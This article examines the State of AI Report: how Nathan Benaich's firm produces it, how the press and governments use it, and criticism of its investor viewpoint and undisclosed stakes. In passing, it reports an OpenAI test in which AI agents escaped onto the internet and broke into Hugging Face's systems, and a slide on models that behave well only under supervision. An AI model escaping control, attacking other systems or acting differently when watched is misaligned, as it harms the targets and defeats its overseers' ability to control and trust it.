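# The State of AI Report: its reception, influence and critics

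## What the report is and how it is made

The State of AI Report is a free slide deck that sums up a year of artificial intelligence, covering research, companies and their finances, politics, and safety problems. Nathan Benaich, a London investor, has published an edition every year since 2018, and his firm, Air Street Capital, produces it. The ninth and latest edition came out on 8 October 2026. Several unrelated publications have almost the same name, including a regular survey of companies by the consultancy McKinsey.

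Journalists and policymakers cite the deck as a reference work, but it comes out of a very small operation with one person in charge.

### Benaich and his firm

Benaich came to AI from biology. He studied it at Williams College in the United States and then took a PhD in cancer research at Cambridge, according to the biographical slides in *State of AI Report* (Benaich and Chalmers, 2024). In *Nathan Benaich*, an interview with the search company Zeta Alpha, he said he spent those years looking through genomic data for genes that might help cancers spread. By the time he submitted his thesis in 2013, he was more interested in how such methods turn into companies, so he went into venture capital. He founded Air Street in 2019.

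A venture capital firm raises a fund from institutions and rich individuals and buys minority stakes in companies too new to be listed on a stock exchange. It then waits, often for ten years, until another company buys them or they list their shares. Many of the stakes end up worthless, so a fund's result depends on the few companies that grow enormously. The firm charges its investors a yearly fee, usually about 2% of the fund, and keeps a share of any profit, usually about 20%. At those rates, which may not be Air Street's, a fund of $232 million would bring in about $4.6 million a year in fees. If its stakes sold for three times what the fund had put in, the profit share would add about $93 million.

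Air Street raised $232 million for its third fund in March 2026. In October 2020 it had closed a fund of $17 million, Kahn (2020) reported in *Twitter and a Supercell billionaire are backing…*. Benaich wrote in *Fund III*, published on the firm's own site, Air Street Press, that investors in the new fund include American university endowments, foundations and hospitals. He plans to invest between $500,000 and $15 million at a time in early-stage companies and up to $25 million in a few older ones. At the end of 2025, the second fund alone held stakes in 18 companies, according to Air Street Press' *2025 Year in Review*.

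Tech.eu's *Nathan Benaich's Air Street raises $232M Fund III* (2026) called the firm's third fund the largest in Europe with a solo general partner. A general partner runs a fund and picks its investments, and most firms have several. Benaich is Air Street's only general partner, so he decides both what the firm invests in and what goes into the report.

### Authors and dates

Benaich told Zeta Alpha that the report grew out of his meetings with Ian Hogarth, a former entrepreneur who was investing in machine-learning companies and who wrote *AI Nationalism*, an influential essay on the geopolitics of the field. Both men read the American analyst Mary Meeker's yearly slide deck about the internet, and nobody had made an equivalent for AI. They wanted a document that researchers at OpenAI or DeepMind would find credible and that politicians could also use. They left the slides a little rough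 to avoid the look of professional marketing.

Hogarth was also an investor, and by 2022 he had co-founded the investment firm Plural, as Orchestrate all the Things' *The State of AI in 2022* noted. The October 2022 edition was his last. In 2023 he took a post working on AI safety for the British government.

| Edition | Published | Credited authors | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 29 June | Benaich and Hogarth | 156 |
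| 2019 | 28 June | Benaich and Hogarth | 136 |
| 2020 | 1 October | Benaich and Hogarth | 177 |
| 2021 | 12 October | Benaich and Hogarth | 188 |
| 2022 | 11 October | Benaich and Hogarth | 114 |
| 2023 | 12 October | Benaich | 163 |
| 2024 | 10 October | Benaich | 213 |
| 2025 | 9 October | Benaich | 313 |
| 2026 | 8 October | Benaich | 244 |

The dates and credits up to 2025 come from Benaich's July 2026 reference page on the *State of AI Report* website. The page counts up to 2025 come from the site's index of editions, Air Street Capital's *State of AI Report*. The 2026 count comes from PyTorchKR's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), a long Korean summary of the deck.

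On that reference page, Benaich lists himself as the sole author since 2023, but the 2024 deck lists two people under "About the authors": Benaich and Alex Chalmers, a former public-policy adviser who was then Air Street's platform lead and wrote regularly for its publishing site.

The first two editions came out in late June and every later one in early October. The publisher gives no reason for the change, which left fifteen months between the second edition and the third. Each edition ends with forecasts for the next twelve months, which Benaich grades in the following one. Early October falls a few weeks before American elections, so he has had to grade some forecasts about them before the vote, including one in 2024 about the misuse of AI media in that year's campaign and one in 2026 about data centres and the midterms. He marked both as partly right.

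### From reading to slides

The Zeta Alpha interview, from shortly after the 2022 edition, is the fullest account of how an edition is made. It is four years old, but what Benaich has written since is consistent with it.

The report starts with Benaich's daily reading. He collects papers, product releases and news from his inbox, Twitter and conversations, and puts the best of it into a newsletter roughly once a month. Some of this material later appears in the report. Air Street Press' *State of AI* (2026), the April 2026 newsletter, opened with the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, and the dispute reappeared in the October report as one of the year's main political stories. The newsletter also highlighted a paper in which changing only the software around a language model made a sixfold difference to its score. The October report made the same point and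 cited another study in support.

An outline follows in June or July, in a shared Google document that lists the year's main events under each heading. The team then drafts many more slides than it will publish and cuts 30 to 50% of them. For 2022 the target was about a hundred slides and the final deck had 114 pages, so the team would have drafted about 160 to 230. That target no longer held by 2025, when the report ran to 313 pages.

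Benaich said in the interview that the choice of material is editorial and that he does not promise to cover everything. The introduction to the 2024 deck describes it as a compilation of the most interesting things its makers had seen. Unlike a statistical yearbook, which has to fill in the same table every year, the report can drop a topic from one edition to the next to make room for something more interesting.

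The team gathers the data for some of the report's charts itself or finds a partner to do so. Zeta Alpha helped to measure which chips researchers use, and Benaich has continued that work in the Compute Index, which tracks AI chip clusters and the chips that papers name. Many other charts use data published by other organisations. *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026), the launch essay that summarises the new edition on the day it appears, uses data from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and the voting site Arena for the ranking of models, from the research group Epoch AI for the falling cost of running models, and from the data company Standard Metrics for the growth of AI start-ups. Other figures are totals that the team added up from public announcements, such as the $138 billion that governments have pledged for national AI programmes, which covers programmes that the team selected.

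Outsiders then review the draft. Benaich told Zeta Alpha that these reviewers come from industry, start-ups and universities, and that they look for gaps, mistakes and unfair descriptions. They also argue with his interpretations, but he keeps any he still thinks are correct. He thanked 17 reviewers by name in the 2025 launch essay, Air Street Press' *The State of AI 2025* (2025), and thanked them as a group in the 2026 essay. Benaich calls this process peer review, and it probably catches many factual errors. But he makes the final decision himself, whereas at a scientific journal an editor can refuse to publish.

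The finished deck goes online as a PDF, with the launch essay and a video. Benaich publishes it under the Creative Commons Attribution licence, so anyone may copy, translate, adapt or sell it if they credit the source. The website also breaks the 2026 edition into nine topics with downloadable tables. PyTorchKR found that some of the website's charts came from an earlier draft than the final PDF, including one on a drug's progress through clinical trials. This is probably because of last-minute revisions, which Benaich mentions making.

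A handful of people produce the report, a deck of two or three hundred pages, over one summer. In summer 2026, Air Street advertised for one research assistant to work remotely for about 30 days between July and September, for a fixed fee of up to $3,000, or at most $100 a day. According to Benaich's reference page, the same person would research the year's progress, build analysis, charts and slides, check facts, coordinate the peer review and help with publication. The fee is only part of the budget, since it excludes Benaich's time and that of his staff, and the April newsletter had already invited applications from research analysts, in the plural. The *State of AI Report 2025* (Benaich, 2025) names three helpers, who were a technology policy fellow at Stanford, a graduate student in computing at Imperial College London and the founder of a site that tracks the AI industry.

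### What a deck contains

A typical edition opens with definitions of technical terms, a summary, and grades for last year's forecasts. Benaich collects the grades from all editions in a public prediction scorecard. The main sections then cover research (new models and what they can do), industry (products, revenue and investment), politics (regulation and rivalry between states) and safety (attempts to find and reduce the technology's dangers). The deck ends with new predictions.

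The report's sections have changed over time. The first three editions had a section on talent, which covered where AI researchers train and work, but recent editions do not. Safety first got its own section in the fifth edition, as Benaich and Hogarth (2022) point out in *State of AI Report 2022*.

A single slide usually has a headline, a sentence or two of summary, some bullet points and a chart. The headline of one 2024 slide is that Meta's Llama 3 had closed the gap between open models, which anyone can download, and closed ones. The text below it gives figures for the training data (15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text), the chips used for the largest version (16,000) and downloads of Llama family models (440 million). Headlines are often jokes or verdicts, such as "OpenAI's reign of terror came to an end, until…" on a slide about rivals catching up with GPT-4. Benaich also draws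 on his own experience, and in the 2026 launch essay he rates three generations of Anthropic's Opus model by how well they worked for him. This makes for good reading, but it mixes evidence and opinion on the same page. To separate them, PyTorchKR's summary marks each opinion as the author's.

In 2025 Benaich added a survey of people who work with AI. The publisher gives the number of respondents as 1,200 or "1,200+", but the exact figure was 1,183, according to Outlook Business' *More than 95% Working Professionals in US, UK & EU Use AI*. Of these, 95% used AI at work or at home, 76% paid for it themselves and 92% said they got more done. Over 90% were highly educated professionals, and in *Guide to AI* Benaich had asked his newsletter's subscribers to take part. People who subscribe to an AI newsletter and answer a survey about AI are likely to use it, which makes the results less surprising.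 In a later summary of the edition, *State of AI Report 2025*, Benaich warns that the respondents were engaged practitioners and that the results don't measure adoption in the population. Outlook Business's headline had already applied the 95% figure to working professionals in general. The website lists nine topics for 2026, none of which is a survey.

### The 2026 edition

In the launch essay, Benaich describes a race among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose models now take only months to approach the top scores on tests meant to last for years. AI has begun to do a real share of the work of building AI. By Anthropic's own measure, its model Claude led 26% of the company's model research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. He thinks robotics is close to the point that language models reached with GPT-2 in 2019, when broad training first began to help with unfamiliar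 tasks. The combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from about $30 billion at the start of the year to $105 billion by late summer. Four American technology companies plan to spend some $733 billion in 2026, much of it on data centres, which 71% of Americans would not want nearby. Governments want control over AI, and in June an American order barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, so the company suspended both for everyone until July. The main safety event is an OpenAI test in which AI agents escaped onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Leaders of the laboratories have since begun to argue about how to slow down. Benaich closes with nine forecasts, and PyTorchKR gives the last of them as "AGI 2027", where AGI means AI that matches people at all economically valuable work.

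### What the publisher means by "independent"

Air Street Capital's web page *About the State of AI* presents the report as the most widely read and trusted independent annual report on AI, and contrasts it with reports that vendors sponsor. The page lists articles that cite the report but gives no readership figures. Benaich's reference page defines "independent" as meaning that no AI vendor or laboratory sponsors the report. Air Street Capital produces the deck and hires the helpers, so it presumably provides the money. The definition covers sponsorship but not shareholdings, so a publisher can call the report independent while owning stakes in companies it covers, as Air Street does.

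## How the press, investors, researchers and governments use it

Air Street Capital says on its web page about the State of AI Report that academic researchers, policymakers, investors and the media widely cite the report, and lists 17 examples. Seven are from the Financial Times, three from Fortune and two from Bloomberg Opinion. The other five are from The Economist, MIT Technology Review, Harvard Business Review, Harvard's Belfer Center and the podcast Hidden Forces.

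Journalists use the report, sometimes as the basis for a whole article. But several of the 17 entries mainly feature one of its authors, and the report's clearest link with a government is also through an author, not the slides.

### What the 17 citations contain

The Financial Times entries are undated and have labels such as "AI markets and geopolitics" and "AI policy and national strategy", which look like themes rather than headlines, so a reader can't tell which articles the publisher means. Most of the other entries have recognisable titles, and the works they list use the report in very different ways.

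Fortune made the fullest use of the report. Five days after the 2024 edition came out, Kahn (2024) led his newsletter with it in *OpenAI’s lead over other AI companies has largely vanished*, calling it "magisterial". He took his headline from the report's finding that models from Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta had equalled OpenAI's GPT-4o or narrowly beaten it on some tests, though OpenAI kept an edge in reasoning with its new o1 model. He also covered the falling cost of running models, the revival of robotics and the report's forecasts. Benaich had correctly predicted that a Hollywood production would use generative AI for visual effects, but his forecast that a company would spend over $1 billion on training a single model was wrong. Kahn picked out two new forecasts and promised to check them a year later, including one that an open alternative to o1 would surpass it on a range of tests.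 Benaich now lists that forecast among his successes, because the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so.

Kahn also wrote that GPT-4o's output cost a hundred times less per token than GPT-4's had at its launch in March 2023. By OpenAI's list prices, the drop was only sixfold, from $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4 at launch to $10 for GPT-4o in October 2024. A hundredfold drop fits GPT-4o mini, a smaller model that cost 60 cents per million. Kahn doesn't make clear whether the figure came from the deck or from his conversation with Benaich. Three days later, the technology forum Slashdot reprinted the passage, including the hundredfold figure, in *OpenAI's Lead Over Other AI Companies Has Largely Vanished* (2024).

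The Economist's *Huge “foundation models” are turbo-charging AI progress* (2022) is a long briefing from June 2022 on the large models that would soon power ChatGPT. It refers to the State of AI Report when it introduces Hogarth as a British entrepreneur and co-author of a widely read annual report. It quotes his warning that "We're building a supercar before we have invented the steering wheel". Its chart of the computing power used to train models draws on a paper by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, several of whom founded Epoch AI that year.

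MIT Technology Review's entry is a December 2025 article by Will Heaven about the year's disappointment with AI. *The Great (And Inevitable) AI Hype Correction of 2025* (JL, 2025) is a blog repost of the article, and its text never mentions the State of AI Report. Heaven bases his argument on the poor reception of GPT-5, an MIT study of failed business pilots and a study by the freelancing company Upwork of what AI agents can do alone. Benaich appears as an investor. He recalls doubting that anyone would pay for the AI avatars made by the start-up Synthesia, and he argues that hype can be useful because it attracts money and talent.

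The podcast entry is episode 448 of Hidden Forces, in which Demetri Kofinas introduced Benaich as the report's creator and interviewed him for two hours. The first hour covered the year's research, including DeepSeek and the new reasoning models, and the second covered business and the rivalry between countries. The report covers the same subjects, so listeners probably heard a good deal of its content. But the publisher is using the word "citation" loosely when it counts this episode, because the guest was the report's own author.

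### Press coverage of new editions

Newspapers and trade sites have also covered the report in articles that its publisher doesn't list. In 2019 Sifted, a news site about European start-ups, summarized the second edition's findings: AI salaries were surging, the United States and China dominated investment, Europe was better at basic research than at selling the results, and large technology companies were buying many of the most promising start-ups. Sifted thought the report offered plenty of interesting context but confirmed much of what people already knew. That may be part of the report's appeal to journalists, who can use it to put numbers on trends their readers have already noticed.

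The following year, Sifted cited the third edition's figure that Google, Amazon and Microsoft had hired 52 senior AI researchers from American universities between 2004 and 2018. Sifted also described Benaich and Hogarth as two of Britain's most active angel investors in AI start-ups, meaning that they put their own money into very young companies.

The trade press covered the 2021 edition. Transform Industry's *China winning university war for AI talent, says investor report* led with the finding that Chinese universities now published the largest volume of high-quality AI research in the world, having published none in 1980. The article also reported the argument that AI research was becoming less democratic, as big technology companies worked with elite universities and passed over the rest.

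In 2025, Science|Business' *State of AI 2025* chose five of the report's charts that mattered to Europeans. The first showed the EU ahead of China in private investment and far behind the United States. Science|Business credited that chart to Air Street Capital and another to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a paper from Epoch AI, so some of what the press takes from the report is other people's data that Benaich has selected and brought to a wider audience.

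The 2026 edition has reached Korean readers through the summary by PyTorchKR, a community of people who use the AI software PyTorch.

### Investors and professionals

Benaich presents the findings on programmes that investors and technology executives follow. On 17 October 2025, eight days after that year's edition appeared, he was on the technology talk show TBPN. The online summary, TBPN Digest's *Nathan Benaich on the State of AI* (2025), has three of his points in its headline: Nvidia's chips had a 90% share of AI research, a measure of computing power had grown a hundredfold in three years, and, as a joke about European policy, the EU's $1.1 billion AI plan was "a house for ants". As in the report, investors get the data together with Benaich's opinion of it as an investor.

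Professionals also share the deck without Benaich's help. Dubach (2025), in *The State of AI Report 2025*, noticed that it was circulating on LinkedIn. The AI newsletter The Batch reviewed it in *The Year AI Went Industrial*, a title that echoes the report's description of 2025 as the start of an industrial era.

Lawyers at the Australian firm Gilbert + Tobin condensed the 313-page 2025 edition into an article that takes about ten minutes to read. They organised it around questions a client might ask, such as what had been overhyped, what had gone unnoticed and who was winning. On who was winning, they quoted Benaich's judgment that OpenAI still led, with China a clear second. They also gave figures behind the chart that Science|Business chose. American companies raised 82% of the year's $133 billion in private AI financing, companies in Europe and the UK just under 9% (about $12 billion),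 and Chinese companies just under 4% (about $5 billion). Science|Business wrote of the EU rather than Europe and the UK, so the two may not be describing the same group of countries.

The lawyers chose several forecasts with legal or commercial consequences. One was that President Trump would renew his effort to ban state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would strike the ban down. Another was that a major retailer would make more than 5% of its online sales through AI agents that complete purchases for customers.

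A digest like this saves readers a lot of time but goes out of date quickly. Gilbert + Tobin's 2025 article, under the heading "The overhyped?", relayed the report's evidence that that year's reasoning models had made only small gains, often within the margin of error, and that an irrelevant remark about how much cats sleep doubled their chance of getting a mathematics problem wrong. By the next edition, models were close to the top scores on mathematics tests, so a client who still relied on the 2025 article would, through no fault of the lawyers, be badly misinformed about what AI can do.

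### How figures lose their limits

Many of the report's figures cover a particular group of people, companies or papers. When others repeat a figure, they often don't mention which group it covers.

| The claim as repeated | Where | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of research uses Nvidia | TBPN Digest, 2025 | AI papers that name the chips they used |
| 44% of US businesses pay for AI tools | Benaich's reference page, 2026 | Businesses in a set of card and bill-payment records from more than 45,000 firms |
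| More than 95% of working professionals in the US, UK and EU use AI | Outlook Business, 2025 | 1,183 people who answered the report's survey |
| China is winning the university war for AI talent | Transform Industry, on the 2021 edition | The volume of high-quality papers from universities |

The first description comes from Air Street Capital's *State of AI Report Compute Index* (2026), which counts the chips that papers cite. Many papers name no chip, so the count doesn't show what hardware they used. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin reported the second more carefully than the publisher did, mentioning the payment records and giving the exact share, 43.8%, up from 5% in January 2023. Benaich's reference page, which he wrote partly for AI systems to read, rounds the figure and applies it to American businesses in general. The firms in the records may be unusually quick or slow to adopt new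 software, so the national figure could differ a lot.

Headlines simplify every kind of research, not only the State of AI Report, but a slide with a joke for a title and one number in large type is easy to quote without its notes. Anyone using a figure from the report should check the slide, and preferably the source named on it.

### Researchers

The publisher names academic researchers first among those who cite the report, but its list of citations includes no article from an academic journal. The closest is *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?*, an August 2020 Belfer Center essay by the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. They argued that China had already become America's equal in AI and would overtake it within a decade unless the United States made a national effort.

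Allison and Schmidt cited the report in the seventh of their essay's 58 footnotes. After explaining that AI covers machine learning and several related technologies, they pointed readers to the 2019 edition for an overview of the field's progress. They took no figures from it, relying instead on the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence for research papers, the *Nikkei Asian Review* for patents and MIT Technology Review for venture capital. They could have used the 2019 edition as evidence, since it had its own findings about investment in the two countries, as Sifted's article shows.

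It is reasonable to cite the report as an overview for newcomers. The report's accuracy matters little there, because the argument about China would be just as strong without the footnote. A scholar who needs a number for an argument has good reason to prefer the organisation that collected it, as The Economist did when it used Sevilla's paper for its chart.

### Governments

The publisher also says that policymakers cite the report and that policy briefs refer to it. However, none of the 17 entries on its list is a government document, and Benaich's reference page doesn't name one either. The publisher calls the list a selection, so it may have left out official citations.

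Schmidt was chairing the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which the US Congress had set up to work out a strategy for AI, when he recommended the report in his essay with Allison. This connection is indirect and doesn't show that the commission used the report.

The link with the British government is much easier to document. On 18 June 2023 the government announced that Hogarth would chair its new Foundation Model Taskforce, with an initial £100 million for research on the safety of large general-purpose AI models. He would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. The taskforce has since become the AI Security Institute, which tests the most advanced models.

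The UK government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, called Hogarth a leading authority on AI and, in the same sentence, said he had co-authored the report since 2018. It also listed his visiting professorship at University College London and the companies he had founded, the concert service Songkick and the investment firm Plural. Officials used his work on the report as evidence that he knew the field, but did not cite any of its findings or forecasts.

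It is hard to say how much the report counted in the decision to appoint him, because he had also recently become prominent for an essay. *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, published in the Financial Times in April 2023, warned that companies were racing towards a technology that might destroy humanity. It called for heavy regulation and for turning the leading laboratories into something like Cern, the European physics centre. The report helped to introduce him here too, as the recommendation site Longreads, in its *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023), described him as an AI investor and the report's co-author. The essay appeared two months before his appointment and dealt with the dangers that the taskforce would study, so it probably mattered more than five years of the report, though the report had helped people to take him seriously.

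In the essay, Hogarth acknowledged being a small shareholder in Anthropic. Tech Monitor, a trade publication, reported when he was appointed that he had invested in more than 50 AI start-ups. The taskforce's research could affect the value of those companies, so the government had to deal with his investments. In the notes to its announcement, the UK government said Hogarth had agreed to measures against conflicts of interest that would apply from when he started the job. For example, he would sell his personal holdings in companies that build foundation models or safety tools for them. Regular checks would follow as the taskforce's work developed.

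Anthropic builds foundation models, so Hogarth's shares in it would have fallen under those terms. The mention of safety tools is more surprising, because in April he had written that he would stop backing companies that contributed to the race but would keep investing in start-ups working on alignment and safety. The government evidently saw a conflict of interest in such investments too, presumably because a taskforce that recommends safety tests can create customers for the companies that sell them.

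These terms applied to Hogarth as a public official but not to Benaich, who continued the report and kept investing in AI companies.

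## Criticism of the investor's viewpoint and conflicts of interest

Critics of the report complain that Benaich looks at AI the way an investor does, that he alone decides what matters, and that he features companies he makes money from. Published criticism is scarce. The main examples are two newsletter pieces and two blog posts, and none of the writers seems to have compared the slides with Air Street's investments.

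### An investor's view of AI

Dubach was the bluntest, writing in October 2025 that a report by the founder of a venture capital firm "obviously comes with a lot of bias". His example was the survey's 95% figure for AI use, but the problem with that figure is who answered the survey. A university that polled the readers of its own AI newsletter would have got much the same result. Dubach partly conceded this in an update, accepting that 1,200 respondents were enough and that the remaining problem was who had chosen to take part. He also liked the report's review of the year's research.

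Last Futurist's newsletter digest, *The State of AI Report 2022 in Summary*, called the 2022 edition one of the better reports on AI. But its writer also thought that the report had a "Venture Capital slant" and hyped the field and its start-ups, and that much of it read like praise for Google's research. These two criticisms don't fit together well, since Air Street makes its money from start-ups. Google also had a strong year. Its Minerva model scored 50.3% on a mathematics test where forecasters had expected the year's best score to be 13%. The report also found, as the digest noted, that investment in AI start-ups had fallen by about 36%, which counts against the charge that it hyped them.

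The technology blogger Stephen E. Arnold objected to the report's cheerfulness. In ArnoldIT's *A Positive State of AI* (2025), he said the 2025 edition was what one would expect from "Silicon Valley- and MBA-type thinking". He worried about medical errors, about teenagers falling in love with chatbots, and about a handful of companies that governments can't control. He singled out the launch essay's claim that the debate on existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity, had cooled. Arnold admitted that he hadn't finished the slides and had worked from the list of findings. The deck had a safety section, with a slide on models that behave well only under supervision, as Benaich noted in a later summary.

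Still, Arnold had noticed a real tendency. The year before, Benaich (2024) had written that talk of existential risk had cooled off, though he added that researchers were still finding weaknesses in the models. In 2023 he told the news site Sifted that being an "AI doomer" was partly a fundraising strategy (Smith, 2023, *‘France is a bit overhyped’*). He was more worried about misinformation and about what AI companion apps might do to young people, which is close to Arnold's own concern. The cooling had ended by October 2026, when Benaich was writing about agents that had attacked another company and laboratory leaders who wanted to slow down.

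It is hard to attribute his earlier view to his job, because Hogarth was also an investor, with shares in Anthropic, and came to believe that the race towards powerful AI might end in catastrophe.

The 2026 launch essay is better evidence of an investor's viewpoint. Benaich writes that software companies lost nearly $285 billion in market value in two weeks in February, after Anthropic released tools for legal, financial and marketing work. He then discusses how investors should judge which companies will survive, using "we" to mean investors. He also reports that AI agents are spreading fastest among people who aren't programmers, including those in legal, sales and recruiting jobs. He calls this a large opportunity but doesn't ask what will happen to those jobs, and none of the website's nine topics for 2026 is about work. The critics have missed this gap, which seems more serious than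 anything they mention.

Sometimes the investor's opinion directly follows a careful use of data. The essay cites Standard Metrics figures showing that the faster-growing companies built around AI expanded by 256% in a year, compared with 90% for similar companies that had added AI to older software. Benaich warns that this doesn't prove that adopting AI causes faster growth, "but I suspect that it does". His firm invests only in companies built around AI, so he presumably held this view before he saw the figures.

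University start-ups are another case. According to Last Futurist, the 2022 deck included the complaint that British universities often demand terms that are bad for founders, such as a large share of the company. A university's shares leave less for the founders and for later investors. Benaich also runs Spinout.fyi, which publishes data on these deals to improve them. The complaint may well be right, and the decks mention Spinout.fyi in his biography, but a university administrator would have presented the issue differently.

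Despite these criticisms, the report is not simply marketing. PyTorchKR was struck by how often the web pages for the 2026 edition explain what a number doesn't measure. The pages warn, for example, against adding the electricity data centres have contracted for to the electricity they already use, and against treating governments' pledges as money spent. Benaich has also been too pessimistic about a fashionable market. In 2024 Benaich and Chalmers predicted that investment in humanoid robots would trail off. Air Street Press explained that the firm was "not entirely convinced" by the market, because the robots performed worse in practice than in their demonstration videos. Benaich's reference page now lists an essay called "Why we were wrong about humanoids".

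### One person's choices

The Last Futurist also made the only published objection to the report's selection, saying it would have chosen different key takeaways for 2022 from Benaich's. But the five it then lists as his come from the 2021 edition. They include the stock-market listings of two AI drug-discovery companies and the rise of China's universities in AI research, both of which are in the summary of Benaich and Hogarth's 2021 deck.

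A different editor would still make a different deck. The Batch saw this partly as a strength. Its review, *The Year AI Went Industrial*, praised the 2025 edition for its detail and evidence, and for keeping a consistent perspective from year to year. That consistency would be hard for a rotating committee to provide, but it also makes any blind spot likely to last just as long.

Benaich's main safeguard is outside review. The 2021 deck lists 14 reviewers, including Andrej Karpathy, who then ran AI at Tesla, and the 2024 deck lists 12. Only Shubho Sengupta is on both lists, so the report doesn't rely on the same small group every year. But at least one reviewer wasn't an outsider. Air Street Press (2023) had thanked Corina Gurau, who reviewed the 2024 edition, for helping to produce the previous one.

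Reviewers are good at spotting a wrong number or an unfair description of a paper, but a pattern in the report's choice of companies is harder to see. For example, a protein expert reviewing a slide about one protein company would need lists of Air Street's investments and the company's rivals to judge whether the choice was fair.

He also invited criticism from anyone in the 2021 and 2024 decks and the 2023 and 2026 launch essays. But he asks readers to send it to him, so others can't see what critics have told him or what he changed as a result.

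### How a conflict could work

A start-up's shares have no daily market price. Their value depends mostly on what new investors agree to pay when the company next raises money, and good publicity can affect that. Suppose a venture capital firm owns 5% of a start-up, which then issues new shares equal to 20% of the enlarged company, reducing the firm's stake to 4%. If the new investors value the whole company at $300 million, the stake is worth $12 million. If favourable attention persuades them to accept $350 million, it is worth $14 million. The firm can show that higher figure to its own investors when it raises its next fund.

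A slide in the State of AI Report could contribute to this by making investors, customers or job applicants aware of a company. The effect would probably be small, since anyone who invests millions will look at the company's accounts. No one has shown that a company raised money, or got a better price, because of the report.

The benefit to Air Street is much clearer. Founders with a promising company can often choose among investors, and Air Street, with one general partner, competes with firms many times its size. A well-known report helps founders find Benaich and gives them a reason to think he understands their work. It also makes him known to endowments and foundations that might invest in his funds.

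The firm makes little effort to separate its publishing from its investing. Air Street's page about the report has appeared under a banner announcing the $232 million fund. In *Air Street Press*, the firm's podcast feed, Benaich presents the report alongside news of portfolio companies and the firm's policy work, and says that an "AI-native investor" should contribute to the community. When he discussed the 2025 edition on The Peel, a podcast for investors, the title of the episode, *The State of AI* (2026), mentioned both the report's findings and advice on "How to Invest in AI Today".

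Air Street can benefit in this way without biasing the report. It gains most when researchers and journalists trust the report, and a reputation for promoting its own companies would damage that trust. Air Street therefore has a commercial incentive to be accurate, at least in part. This incentive does less to prevent optimism about AI as a whole, because every company in Benaich's portfolio gains when investors are enthusiastic about AI, and readers who trust him on individual companies may not notice a general optimism that they share.

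### What Benaich discloses

The 2021 deck has a page near the end headed "Conflicts of interest", where Benaich and Hogarth declare that they have "a number of conflicts of interest" because they invest in or advise companies whose work they cite, either personally or through funds. The page lists four of Hogarth's investments (Anthropic, ClipDrop, Faculty AI and LabGenius) but none of Benaich's.

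Three slides earlier, the two men had predicted that Anthropic would establish itself as a "third pole" of research into human-level AI. No note beside the forecast disclosed that Hogarth owned shares in the company. The forecast was also shrewd, and in 2026 Benaich ranked Anthropic as one of the three leading laboratories. Hogarth may have bought the shares and made the forecast because he expected the company to succeed, but readers can't tell whether the forecast came from sincere belief or self-interest, since both could have led to the same prediction.

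By 2024 the disclosure had become less specific. Benaich and Chalmers kept the earlier sentence but named no companies, giving only the address of Air Street's portfolio page. But that page covers the firm's investments, while the declaration also covers personal holdings and advisory work. The firm can also update the page at any time, so it may not show what Benaich owned when he wrote a particular edition. The disclosure is also on slide 208, far from the slides it concerns. Slide 22, for example, mentions an image model from Black Forest Labs, in which Benaich now has a stake, but doesn't indicate whether he had one then.

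The Batch's 2025 review remarked that Benaich "acknowledges unspecified conflicts of interest". This criticism is precise because it accepts that he discloses conflicts and objects to how little he discloses. Vague disclosure had already left room for suspicion in 2022, when Last Futurist noticed several mentions of Adept, a start-up building AI agents, and guessed that they were "likely a sponsored product placement". The writer gave no evidence of payment, and the publisher says that no AI vendor sponsors the report. But readers who wonder why a company keeps appearing need to know whether Benaich owns part of it. A general declaration at the end doesn't tell them, but a few words on the slide would.

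The 2023 edition praised the avatar company Synthesia and said that 44% of the Fortune 100, America's largest companies by revenue, used its technology. Smith's article on the report noted in brackets that Synthesia was an Air Street portfolio company. Smith also reported Benaich's praise for ElevenLabs, a voice company whose backers included the much larger firm Andreessen Horowitz, so Benaich does recommend companies that other investors have backed.

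The 2026 launch essay is better than the 2024 deck in this respect because Benaich names some of his investments in his argument.

### The robotics passage

In the essay, Benaich argues that robotics is approaching its GPT-2 moment and adds that he sees this through his investments in "companies like Sereact, Wayve, Black Forest Labs and Odyssey". He then describes the work of three companies:

| Company | Work described | Stake stated in the essay |
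|---|---|---|
| Skild | A robot model that performs unfamiliar tasks after seeing a video demonstration | No |
| Wayve | A simulator that turns recorded drives into scenes where an AI driver can try other actions | Yes |
| Odyssey | A model that learns to control robots, cars and games | Yes |

Benaich states a stake in two of the three companies, Wayve and Odyssey, which seems a high share, but the text is not especially flattering to them. Only Skild, in which he states no stake, gets performance figures, with 66% on the company's own measure of success against 9% for a comparison system. Benaich notes that other road users in Wayve's simulation follow their recorded paths and so can't react to the AI driver. He attributes Odyssey's results to the company's own experiments and calls them early.

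The count also depends heavily on which passage is examined. In the essay's passage on biology and medicine, Benaich names nine companies, including AstraZeneca and GSK, and identifies only Profluent, which designs proteins, as one of his own investments. The full edition also covers a wider range of companies than the essay. PyTorchKR chose Waymo's 220 million driverless miles as the representative figure for the robotics topic, but the launch essay doesn't mention Waymo, which competes with Wayve.

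Whether two out of three is suspicious depends on which companies Benaich could reasonably have chosen. Suppose eight companies had done equally notable work, including the four he names as investments. Three picks at random would include at least two of his own half the time. With twenty such companies, including the same four, this would happen only about one time in eleven. Nobody has published a list of such companies, and people would disagree about which ones belong on it.

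Even a complete list wouldn't settle the matter, because Benaich tries to invest in the companies that he expects to do the best work. If he chooses well, they will appear in any fair survey more often than chance would suggest. Timing matters too, because praise that came before an investment would be less worrying than praise that came after it. The 2023 edition had already featured two of Wayve's models, according to Smith, who marked Synthesia as a portfolio company but not Wayve. The essay doesn't say when Benaich invested.

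Counting mentions would miss a more basic problem with the passage. Its main claim is that the whole field of robotics is close to a breakthrough, and if investors believe that, all four of his named companies benefit, including the two whose work he doesn't describe.

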